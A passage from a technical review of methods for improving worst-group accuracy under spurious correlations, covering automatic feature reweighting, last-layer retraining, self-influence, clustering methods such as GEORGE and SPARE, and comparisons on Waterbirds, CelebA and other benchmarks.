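### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs a group label for every example it uses to refit the last layer. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace these labels with weights that depend on the network's own predictions. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) works as follows:

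1. Split the training data at random into 80% and 20%, and train a network with ERM on the larger part until it converges.
2. Run the network on the other 20% and record the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it gives to the correct class of each example.
3. Turn these probabilities into fixed weights and retrain only the last layer on the weighted 20%.

The weight of example *i* is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma p_j}}$$

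The class factor *β<sub>y</sub>* is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class *y*, and *γ* controls how strongly the weights favour poor predictions. The last layer, with parameters *φ*, then minimizes

$$J_{\text{AFR}}(\phi)=\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$$

where *φ̂* is the last layer from the first step. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, which limits overfitting and the loss of accuracy on majority examples.

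With *γ* = 4, an example with *p* = 0.95 gets a factor of *e*<sup>−3.8</sup> = 0.022, and one with *p* = 0.1 gets *e*<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.67. If both belong to the same class, the second counts 30 times as much. Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so a waterbird with *p* = 0.1 counts about 99 times as much as a landbird with *p* = 0.95.

A fifth of Waterbirds is 959 images, about 48 of which contradict the correlation. If those 48 all had *p* = 0.1 and the rest had *p* = 0.95, the 48 would go from 5% to 61% of the total weight, even without the class factor. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which Qiu and colleagues measure by 1/Σ*μ<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>. In this example, it falls from 959 images to about 125.

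On the real data, the weights came close to balancing the groups. At *γ* = 4.4, each of the four groups had 15% to 31% of the total weight, whereas their shares of the training data range from 1.2% to 73%. Worst-group accuracy was close to its best at *γ* = 6 and declined only slowly up to *γ* = 30.

JTT must stop training its first model before the model memorizes the minority examples. AFR can train its network to convergence because it uses the network to weight only examples held out from that training. Like JTT, however, AFR tends to give mislabeled examples a high weight.

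### Accuracy and cost

Qiu and colleagues ran AFR themselves and took most of the other results from earlier papers. The fifth dataset consists of chest X-rays from two sources, with pneumonia as the target and the source as the spurious attribute. ERM's worst-group accuracy on it was 4.4%. The last column shows how much longer training took than with ERM, averaged over the datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays | Extra time |
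|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 52.3% | 205% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% | – | 550% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% | 6% |

AFR has higher worst-group and average accuracy than JTT on every dataset except CivilComments, though its lead in worst-group accuracy is less than a point on CelebA and MultiNLI. Its gains on the worst groups therefore do not come with more mistakes on common examples than JTT makes.

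The methods differ much more clearly in training time. JTT takes about three times as long as ERM, although it trains only twice, because its strong penalty slows the first round and the repeated examples lengthen the second. AFR can store the features once and refit the last layer in less than a minute. This matters most when a developer tries many settings, because each new setting in JTT requires another full training run.

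AFR still needs some group labels, since Qiu and colleagues chose *γ*, *λ* and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that such labels should be used to train the model, not only to tune it. The better choice depends on how many labels there are. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation data, about five images, AFR reached nearly its full gain, while DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups well, so AFR succeeded mainly because its results depend little on the settings. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

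### A balance that predictions cannot provide

AFR also falls furthest behind DFR on CelebA, at 82.0% against 88.3%. Accuracy is lowest on blond men and second lowest on blond women, who are about 16 times as common, so raising *γ* moves much more weight to blond women than to blond men. At *γ* = 4, retraining raised accuracy on both blond groups but lowered it on the other two. Retraining the last layer on the same data with weights that balanced the true groups reached about 86%.

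A different formula would not solve this, because any weight that depends only on the network's predictions and the class label must be the same for a blond woman and a blond man with the same *p*. If blond women outnumber blond men at every value of *p*, their total weight will be larger. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to balance the groups as closely as possible, using weights computed only from predictions and class labels. Its weights also failed to balance CelebA, and the function it learned was close to AFR's exponential.

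### Balancing only the classes

With *γ* = 0, the exponential factor is 1 for every example, and AFR only balances the classes. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, studied a similar method, class-balanced last-layer retraining, which draws held-out examples from each class equally often. They took the held-out data from the validation set, whose group counts determine how much this changes the balance between groups:

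| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group's share of the held-out data | 11.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Smallest share after class balancing | 25.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

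On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also balances the groups exactly, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation set. On CivilComments, which has four groups in this version, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. The results on both datasets nearly match DFR's. Class balancing changes nothing on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. On CelebA, it helps a great deal, but blond men make up only 3% of the weighted data, compared with 25% in DFR.

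The retraining set often doesn't need to be fully group-balanced. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set and replaced part of its worst-group data with the same number of other examples from the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group data left, retraining still achieved an average of 67% of the possible gain over ERM. In CelebA, the blond examples in this set were 23 men and 161 women.

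### Selecting examples by disagreement

On CelebA and MultiNLI, where class balancing falls short, LaBonte and colleagues looked for a smaller and better balanced set within the held-out data. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), does not need group labels for the selected examples. It asks only for their class labels, and uses group labels on separate validation data to choose settings:

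1. Train a network with ERM and keep an early-stopped version of it.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples without labels and measure how much their predictions differ.
3. Ask annotators for the class labels of the *n* examples with the largest differences.
4. Starting from the network's existing last layer, continue to train that layer on these examples with balanced classes.

The second step compares the two sets of class probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one version gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. If both give it 0.1, the divergence is zero, even if the image shows a waterbird. SELF therefore misses minority examples that both versions get wrong with the same confidence. However, a wrong label cannot cause an example to be selected, because the selection does not use labels.

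LaBonte and colleagues compared this rule with two others, a random choice and a choice of the examples with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over three runs:

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% ± 1.9 | 80.2% ± 6.4 | 65.0% ± 4.0 | 80.5% ± 1.6 |
| Highest loss, final model | 92.6% ± 0.8 | 83.0% ± 6.1 | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 62.7% ± 4.6 |
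| Highest loss, early model | 92.2% ± 0.7 | 80.4% ± 3.9 | 73.3% ± 1.2 | 65.8% ± 7.6 |
| Disagreement | 93.0% ± 0.3 | 83.9% ± 0.9 | 70.7% ± 2.5 | 79.1% ± 2.1 |

Selecting examples by disagreement brings SELF within about three points of DFR on every dataset. It used less than 3% of the held-out class labels, in some cases as few as 20, and no second full training run. But it beats random selection by only 2.5 points on average, and on CivilComments random selection did slightly better. On CelebA, random selection also beat class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data (73.7%), so some of SELF's advantage may come from briefly adjusting an existing layer.

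The two loss-based rules fail on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as the first network trains. An early model is therefore less biased than the final one, contrary to JTT's assumption. Disagreement can still reveal minority examples, because it doesn't matter which of the two models relies more on the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model. They also suggest that the highest-loss examples are often noisy or too hard to learn with fixed features. On MultiNLI, the retrained last layer got none of the selected high-loss examples right, yet its worst-group accuracy on test data was higher than when disagreement was used to select examples.

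### Why retraining the last layer helps

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain in worst-group accuracy that group balance did not seem to explain. They held out part of the training data at random, trained a class-balanced network on the rest, and retrained its last layer on the held-out part, again with balanced classes. Both parts had the same group imbalance. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels.

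Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why retraining the last layer on held-out data works. Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for the features of all training examples in a class to shrink towards their mean. Majority examples dominate that mean, so a last layer trained on collapsed features would be biased. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so gradient descent on them would tend towards the max-margin classifier, which earlier theory had shown to have the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

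The researchers measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes, Σ<sub>*W*</sub>, with the spread between class means, Σ<sub>*B*</sub>:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

*C* is the number of classes, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of division. For example, if there is one feature, the two class means are −1 and +1, and the variance within each class is 0.25, then the value is 0.25/2 = 0.125. Under full collapse, it would be zero.

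Three results went against the hypothesis:

- The measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. It had not approached zero on any of the four datasets even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.
- The retrained last layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.
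- A wider margin for a group did not reliably go with higher test accuracy on that group. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the initial training data and the held-out data. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data constant, and for a fair comparison they trained ERM on both parts together. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out data had a worse balance. A last layer retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The pattern was less regular on CelebA, and on MultiNLI accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

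With the benchmarks' usual group proportions, retraining without balancing was never clearly better than ERM without balancing. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute most of the "free lunch" to weak baselines. The ERM networks for CelebA and CivilComments were trained on classes balanced by repeated sampling, which can reduce worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained. Retraining a linear layer on fixed features is more stable, so it recovered the accuracy lost in the first stage.

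For Waterbirds, they point out that class-balanced retraining used the validation set, which is better balanced. This explains the 92.6% in the earlier table but not the rise from 72.6% to 77.4%, which came from training data alone. But that gain is modest, given that the ERM figure has a standard deviation of 3.2 points and the retraining figure comes from the best of four ways to split the data.

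If group balance is the main cause, class-balanced retraining can help only to the extent that it also balances the groups, as the comparison of the four datasets suggests. By the same reasoning, AFR is a detection method like JTT. Its held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data, so its advantage has to come from the weights, and that advantage disappears when predictions no longer separate the groups, as on CelebA. Using such weights takes little compute when only the last layer is retrained, but last-layer retraining does not find minority examples by itself.

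Hill and colleagues expect DFR to be roughly an upper limit for last-layer methods without group labels, but the limit is not strict. On MultiNLI, selecting the examples with the highest loss under an early model gave 73.3%, while DFR gave 70.8% in the same study, and equal groups do not seem to be the best mixture for that dataset. Hill and colleagues also found a few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments in which retraining beat every version of ERM, so the choice of individual examples may still matter.

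### Features the network never learned

A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck, where the task was to identify the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer recognized vehicles almost as well as a network trained without digits. When the digit always matched, the refitted layer did about as well as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had learned hardly anything about vehicles that the last layer could use.

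DFR's success on Waterbirds depends heavily on earlier training with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.9%, probably because the dataset's 4,795 images are too few to learn what birds look like. When the network was trained on ImageNet and only its last layer was trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, so the network had learned much of what the last layer needs before any training on data with the spurious correlation. On CelebA, which has far more images, DFR reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

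Retraining the last layer may recover only part of the useful information in a network's features. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, one such network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

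A network sometimes computes a useful feature in an earlier layer but loses it before the last one. To use such features, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrain a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Learning a feature that no layer computes still requires training the network itself.

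## Signals other than loss

Most of the methods so far find minority examples by their loss or by a model's mistakes, which is nearly the same thing. Loss is a flawed signal because it is high for mislabelled examples as well as minority examples, and it falls to near zero on both once training converges.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much of an error set consists of minority examples. If the spurious attribute matches the label on a share *ρ* of the data, and the model's answer follows that attribute with probability 1 − *ε*, then

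$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{misclassified})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With *ρ* = 0.95 and *ε* = 0.02, the share is 72%. The formula assumes correct labels. If a random 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset were wrong, about 60% of the error set would be mislabelled majority examples, and only 29% would be correctly labelled minority examples.

Convergence is the reason that JTT has to stop its first round early, and choosing the moment usually takes group labels on validation data.

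### Self-influence and wrong labels

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one example were missing from its training data, without retraining the model. Self-influence applies this to the example's own loss. For an example *z*, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

Here ∇*ℓ*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. With a single parameter, self-influence is the squared gradient divided by the curvature.

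A standard way to find wrong labels is to score each training example by how much the loss on its label would rise if the example were left out of training. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" would have a high score because nothing else in the training data would lead a network to call it a cat. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog has a low score because the network can still learn its label from the other photographs of dogs.

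Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, reasoned that minority examples should stand out in the same way, since they also contradict what the network has learned. But on biased benchmarks, the precision of plain self-influence was mostly below 25%. They attribute this to the real features that minority examples share with the majority. If a photograph of a gull in a desert is removed from the training set, the photographs of gulls at sea still help the network recognize it.

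They therefore compute the score with a network that has learned as little as possible about the real task:

1. Train a network for five epochs with generalized cross entropy (GCE), the loss that LfF uses to amplify bias.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example, using only the parameters of the last layer to keep *H* small.
3. Select the 100 examples with the highest scores in each class.
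4. Repeat this with two other random initializations and keep only the examples that all three runs selected.
5. Fine-tune a fully trained model for 100 steps on the selected examples, along with randomly drawn other examples at a tenth of the weight.

The next table compares the scores from ordinary and GCE training, both after five epochs. Jung and colleagues selected exactly as many examples as there are minority examples, so each figure is both the precision and the recall:

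| Dataset | Minority share | Ordinary training | GCE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |

GCE training helps in every row but one. The exception is Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% minority, where it finds far fewer minority images.

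Keeping only the images that all three runs select raises precision but lowers recall. On that dataset, a single run selected 1,000 images with a precision of 13%, while the overlap of three runs contained about 200 with a precision of 46%. Recall fell from roughly 59% to 41%, assuming 225 minority images among 45,000. With a 5% minority, the overlap had a precision of 97% but contained only about 18% of the minority images. The overlap therefore suits a method that fine-tunes on a small, clean set.

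On Waterbirds, the selected set had a precision of 64%, and fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%. On BFFHQ, precision was similar (66%), but accuracy on minority images rose only from 53.5% to 56.0%, so precise detection does not guarantee a large gain. The method also reduces accuracy less than LfF does when the data contain no correlation. On a balanced version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.0% with ERM, 73.6% with the method and 63.4% with LfF.

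Convergence is still a problem for self-influence. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its precision fell as training continued and the network learned more of the real task. Stopping early makes the score less accurate, because the formula is most accurate near convergence, where the gradients are small. After five epochs, the score can rank examples but can't reliably estimate the effect of removing one.

### Telling wrong labels from minority examples

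Jung and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks without added label errors, so their results do not show how it would rank the two kinds of example in the same dataset. The formula suggests when it could separate them. For a last layer that computes one score for two classes, self-influence reduces to

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}=(1-p)^2\;\varphi^{\top}H^{-1}\varphi$$

where *p* is the probability of the labelled class and *φ* is the list of features. The factor (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> rises with the loss. The rest of the formula does not depend on the example's own label. It measures how unusual the combination of features is.

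Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1, and the two agree in 95% of the images. If every image contributes equally to *H*, *φ*<sup>⊤</sup>*H*<sup>−1</sup>*φ* is 19 times as large for a waterbird on land as for a landbird on land. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird would therefore score much lower than a real waterbird on land with the same *p*.

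This difference disappears if the network represents only the background, because the two images then have the same features. Jung and colleagues push the network toward representing only the background to make minority examples easier to find. Their version of the score may therefore be worse than the original at distinguishing minority examples from errors.

Little evidence comes from data that contain both minority examples and label errors. Jo and colleagues' test on Waterbirds with 30% flipped labels is the most direct, but their method needs group labels because it compares examples to known minority examples. Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL with label noise and measured the effect on AUC for women, but they did not measure how much weight ARL gave to mislabeled examples.

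### Clustering learned features

Another approach is to look for hidden groups within each class, whether or not a model misclassifies them. GEORGE, a method from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a network with ERM, clusters each class's examples by their features, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Because GEORGE clusters features, it can work on a network that has finished training, as long as the groups still have different features.

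*No Subclass Left Behind* reports that its method, GEORGE, improves worst-group accuracy by up to 22 points over ERM. On CelebA, GEORGE remained far behind group DRO, but nearly matched it when the clusters were built from the features of BiT, an image network pretrained on other data. Evidently the second stage, which trains a model using the clusters, was good enough, and the ERM features kept the clusters from matching the real groups.

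GEORGE can also find groups that do not involve a spurious correlation. In one test, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data contain only a twentieth of the usual number of eights. Garg and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 93.9% for ERM, 95.7% for GEORGE and 96.8% for group DRO. But GEORGE did not help on skin photographs where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Its AUC on images without patches was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for ERM.

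### Clustering the outputs of the first epochs

SPARE (separate early and resample), from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, clusters a network's outputs after the first epochs. It relies on a theorem about a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. After *t* steps, the core feature of class *c* and a spurious feature *s* push the output towards class *c* by approximately

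$$f_{\text{core}}\propto t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f_{\text{spurious}}\propto t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

The lengths ‖*v*‖ measure how strong the features are, *n<sub>c</sub>* is the size of the class, and *n<sub>c,s</sub>* and *n<sub>c′,s</sub>* count the examples with feature *s* in class *c* and in the other class. If the bird and the background were equally strong, the group sizes in Waterbirds would give these outputs, where positive values mean "waterbird":

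| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| Waterbirds on land | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Landbirds on water | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 |
| Landbirds on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |

Within each class, the two groups' outputs are 0.9 apart. The two minority groups, which are in different classes, have almost the same output, so the method has to cluster each class separately. Yang and colleagues also prove that the network goes on to rely almost entirely on the spurious feature for majority examples if that feature is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature.

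SPARE has four steps:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Cluster the examples of each class by the network's output. Choose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one.
3. Give each example in a cluster *V* the weight *w* = 1/|*V*|, where |*V*| is the cluster's size.
4. Continue training on batches in which the chance of drawing an example is proportional to *w<sup>λ</sup>*.

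With *λ* = 1, all clusters in a class contribute equally, and with a larger *λ*, small clusters contribute more than large ones. SPARE sets *λ* from the silhouette score.

Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on three image datasets. UrbanCars has images of urban and country cars with two spurious attributes, the background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

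| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE's groups account for much of its lead over GEORGE. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's clusters, 11.4 points more than with GEORGE's. SPARE's sampling rule added another four points. On CelebA, SPARE's clusters mainly followed gender, while the groups that JTT and EIIL inferred mainly followed hair colour, which is the class itself.

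SPARE also beats methods that use true group labels, which is harder to explain. Sampling the true groups equally gave only 86.3% on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues suggest that inferred groups can be more informative than the labelled ones. A simpler possibility is that *λ* was above 1, which gave small clusters more than an equal share.

Yang and colleagues also applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious correlation. They looked through the clusters from a few early epochs and noticed that the network linked green leaves to insects and classified many frogs as insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure how many minority examples each method had found:

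| Method | Recall of minority examples | Accuracy on minority insects | Accuracy on minority frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 88.3% | 69.2% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |

The frog group may have only 26 test images, since all the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/26. In that case, SPARE classified three more frog images correctly than ERM.

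SPARE is easier to tune than JTT because its search range is short, whereas Yang and colleagues searched up to epoch 60 for JTT. On the benchmarks, they still used group labels on validation data to choose between the first and second epochs for SPARE. On Restricted ImageNet, people inspected the clusters instead.

Clustering by output does not filter out wrong labels. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird would have an output near −1.49, closer to those of waterbirds on land than to those of waterbirds on water. It would join the cluster of waterbirds on land or form an even smaller one with other mislabelled examples, and SPARE would give it a high weight either way.

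### Distance to the class centres

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues compare each example's features with the average features of every class. If the background dominates the features, a waterbird on land should be closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average.

They prove this for a simple model with two classes, in which the core feature is +1 or −1, the spurious feature is +*B* or −*B*, and the two agree with probability *ρ*. The nearest centre separates minority from majority examples exactly when

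$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

At *ρ* = 0.95, *B* must exceed 1.05, so the spurious feature needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature. At *ρ* = 0.6, *B* must exceed 2.2. With *ρ* = 0.95 and *B* = 1.5, and writing each point as (background, bird), the waterbird centre is at (1.35, 1) and the landbird centre is at (−1.35, −1). A waterbird on land, at (−1.5, 1), has a squared distance of 8.1 from the waterbird centre and 4.0 from the landbird centre.

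The method, neutralizing spurious features (NSF), uses this split in five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and compute the centre of each class.
2. Divide each class into the examples nearest to their own centre and those nearer to another.
3. Average the means of the two parts, so that each counts equally however small it is. In the example, this gives a neutral waterbird centre with a background value of 0 and a bird value of 1.
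4. Learn a scale and a shift for each feature that move all examples towards the neutral centre of their class. This shrinks the features that vary within classes, such as the background.
5. Train a new classifier on the transformed features, drawing equally from both parts of the data. Use a suspected minority example only if it is now nearest to the neutral centre of its own class.

The check in the last step could remove many mislabelled images. With the background ignored, a real waterbird on land should be close to the other waterbirds, while a mislabelled landbird should still be close to the landbirds. If 70 mislabelled landbirds on land were added to the 56 real waterbirds on land in the simple model, the bird value of the neutral waterbird centre would fall from 1 to 0.44, still far from the landbirds' −1. Li and colleagues do not present the check as a label filter, and they added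 no label errors in their main experiments.

Their results need a further comparison because they used validation data to learn the transformation. As LaBonte and colleagues found, retraining the last layer on validation data can raise worst-group accuracy a great deal with class balancing alone:

| Dataset | ERM | NSF | Class-balanced last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
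| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 73.7% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 64.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 80.4% |

The last column comes from a separate study, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. NSF has a clear advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI, where class balancing leaves the groups unbalanced, but not on the other two datasets.

Another test does support the split on Waterbirds. When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts of each class with random examples, worst-group accuracy after the transformation was only 74.0%. NSF also raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for JTT and 74.5% for group DRO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less suitable for weaker biases, which is consistent with the condition on *B*.

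### Blurring images after convergence

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* tests whether blurring an image changes a fully trained network's prediction. The idea is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and minority images by memorized details. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the broad colours of the background, so it should change the predictions for minority images more often.

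The method has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM until it converges.
2. Blur every training image and flag it if the predicted class changes.
3. Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images, and retrain from the original starting point with all of these parts drawn equally often.

For an image *x<sub>i</sub>*, a network *f* and a blur *T*, the flag is

$$s_i=\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max f(T(x_i))\ne\arg\max f(x_i)\right]$$

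The flag needs no threshold, stopping epoch or group labels, and takes only two predictions per image to compute. The blur width still has to be chosen, and on Waterbirds it was 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image width.

The last column of the next table is calculated from the numbers of flagged images:

| Group | Images | Flagged | Share of the original data | Share in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
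| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 73.0% | 41% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 3.8% | 9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 1.2% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 22.0% | 37% |

The method flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. Retraining on this division raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing the true groups in the same way gave 85.8%.

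The shares in the table help explain the remaining gap. Waterbirds rise from 2% to about 24% of the images with a land background but still make up about 81% of those with a water background, so the background still helps predict the type of bird. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land, but only from 77.8% to 81.0% for landbirds on water. Balancing the true groups raised accuracy for landbirds on water to 89.7%.

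The paper covers only one dataset and one random seed, and it does not compare the method with other detectors under matched conditions or vary the width of the blur. Preliminary experiments suggest that the signal is weaker earlier in training, whereas JTT and SPARE require one that is stronger earlier.

Memorization may not be the only reason the method works on Waterbirds. Blurring also hides the beak and feathers, so a network that had learned to recognize the birds themselves could change its prediction for a waterbird on land too. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, the method might flag majority examples instead.

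Mislabelled images are likely to remain a problem. A converged network has memorized their labels too, and its prediction could return to the true class when the image is blurred. The method does not require stopping training early, but it gives no obvious way to tell mislabelled images from minority examples.

### Assumptions about minority examples

Each signal depends on a different assumption about what sets minority examples apart. The last column gives the likely outcome for a landbird on land with the label "waterbird", judging by how each method works:

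| Signal | How minority examples should differ | Mislabelled landbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence in a biased network | The other training examples do not support their labels | Selected |
| Feature clusters (GEORGE) | Their features form a separate cluster within the class | Depends on the features |
| Early outputs (SPARE) | They receive different outputs in the first epochs | Upweighted |
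| Class centres (NSF) | They are nearer to another class until the spurious features are removed | Probably excluded |
| Blurring | Their predictions depend on details that blurring removes | Probably flagged |

Early detection also shares LfF's assumption that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one. Garg and colleagues point out that separating examples by a model's mistakes fails if the minority's features are easy to learn, and the same limit applies to SPARE and to self-influence in a biased network. GEORGE and the blurring method do not depend on that early phase, but they work only if the groups still differ in the trained network's features or in its response to blurring. Unlike the other four, NSF checks whether a suspected minority example resembles its labelled class once the spurious features are removed, but this check depends on how accurately the spurious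 features have been identified.

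## How the methods compare under equal conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with ERM and a few earlier methods. The methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have, so the rankings in these papers also depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each one. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024), which introduced TAB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted the hyperparameters that a range of methods add to those of ERM. The next table uses their counts, except for ARL, LWBC, AFR and SPARE, where the number follows from how the method works.

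| Method | Signal | When computed | Selection | Models trained | Extra settings | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Highest current losses | Every step | Changing | 1 | 1 | Validation |
| ARL | Weights from an adversary | Every step | Changing | 2 | 1 or more | None |
| EIIL | Outputs of a frozen reference model | Once | Fixed | 2 | 1 or more | Validation |
| LfF | Biased model's loss relative to the debiased model's | Every step | Changing | 2 | 1 | Validation |
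| LWBC | Share of a committee that is wrong | Every batch | Changing | 40 small ones and 1 classifier | 3 or more | Validation |
| JTT | Mistakes of a briefly trained model | Once | Fixed | 2 | 2 | Validation |
| AFR | Low probability of the correct class | Once | Fixed | 1 and a new last layer | 2 | Validation |
| GEORGE | Clusters of learned features | Once | Fixed | 2 | 4 or more | None |
| SPARE | Clusters of early outputs | Once | Fixed | 1 | 1 | Validation |
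| TAB | Each example's loss throughout training | Once | Fixed | 2 | 0 | None |
| Group DRO | True groups | Every step | Changing | 1 | 4 | Training and validation |

### ERM with a wider search

For every method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained each combination five times, and chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides ERM, JTT and group DRO, they tested reweighting (drawing from each class or group equally often) and subsampling (discarding examples until the classes or groups are the same size).

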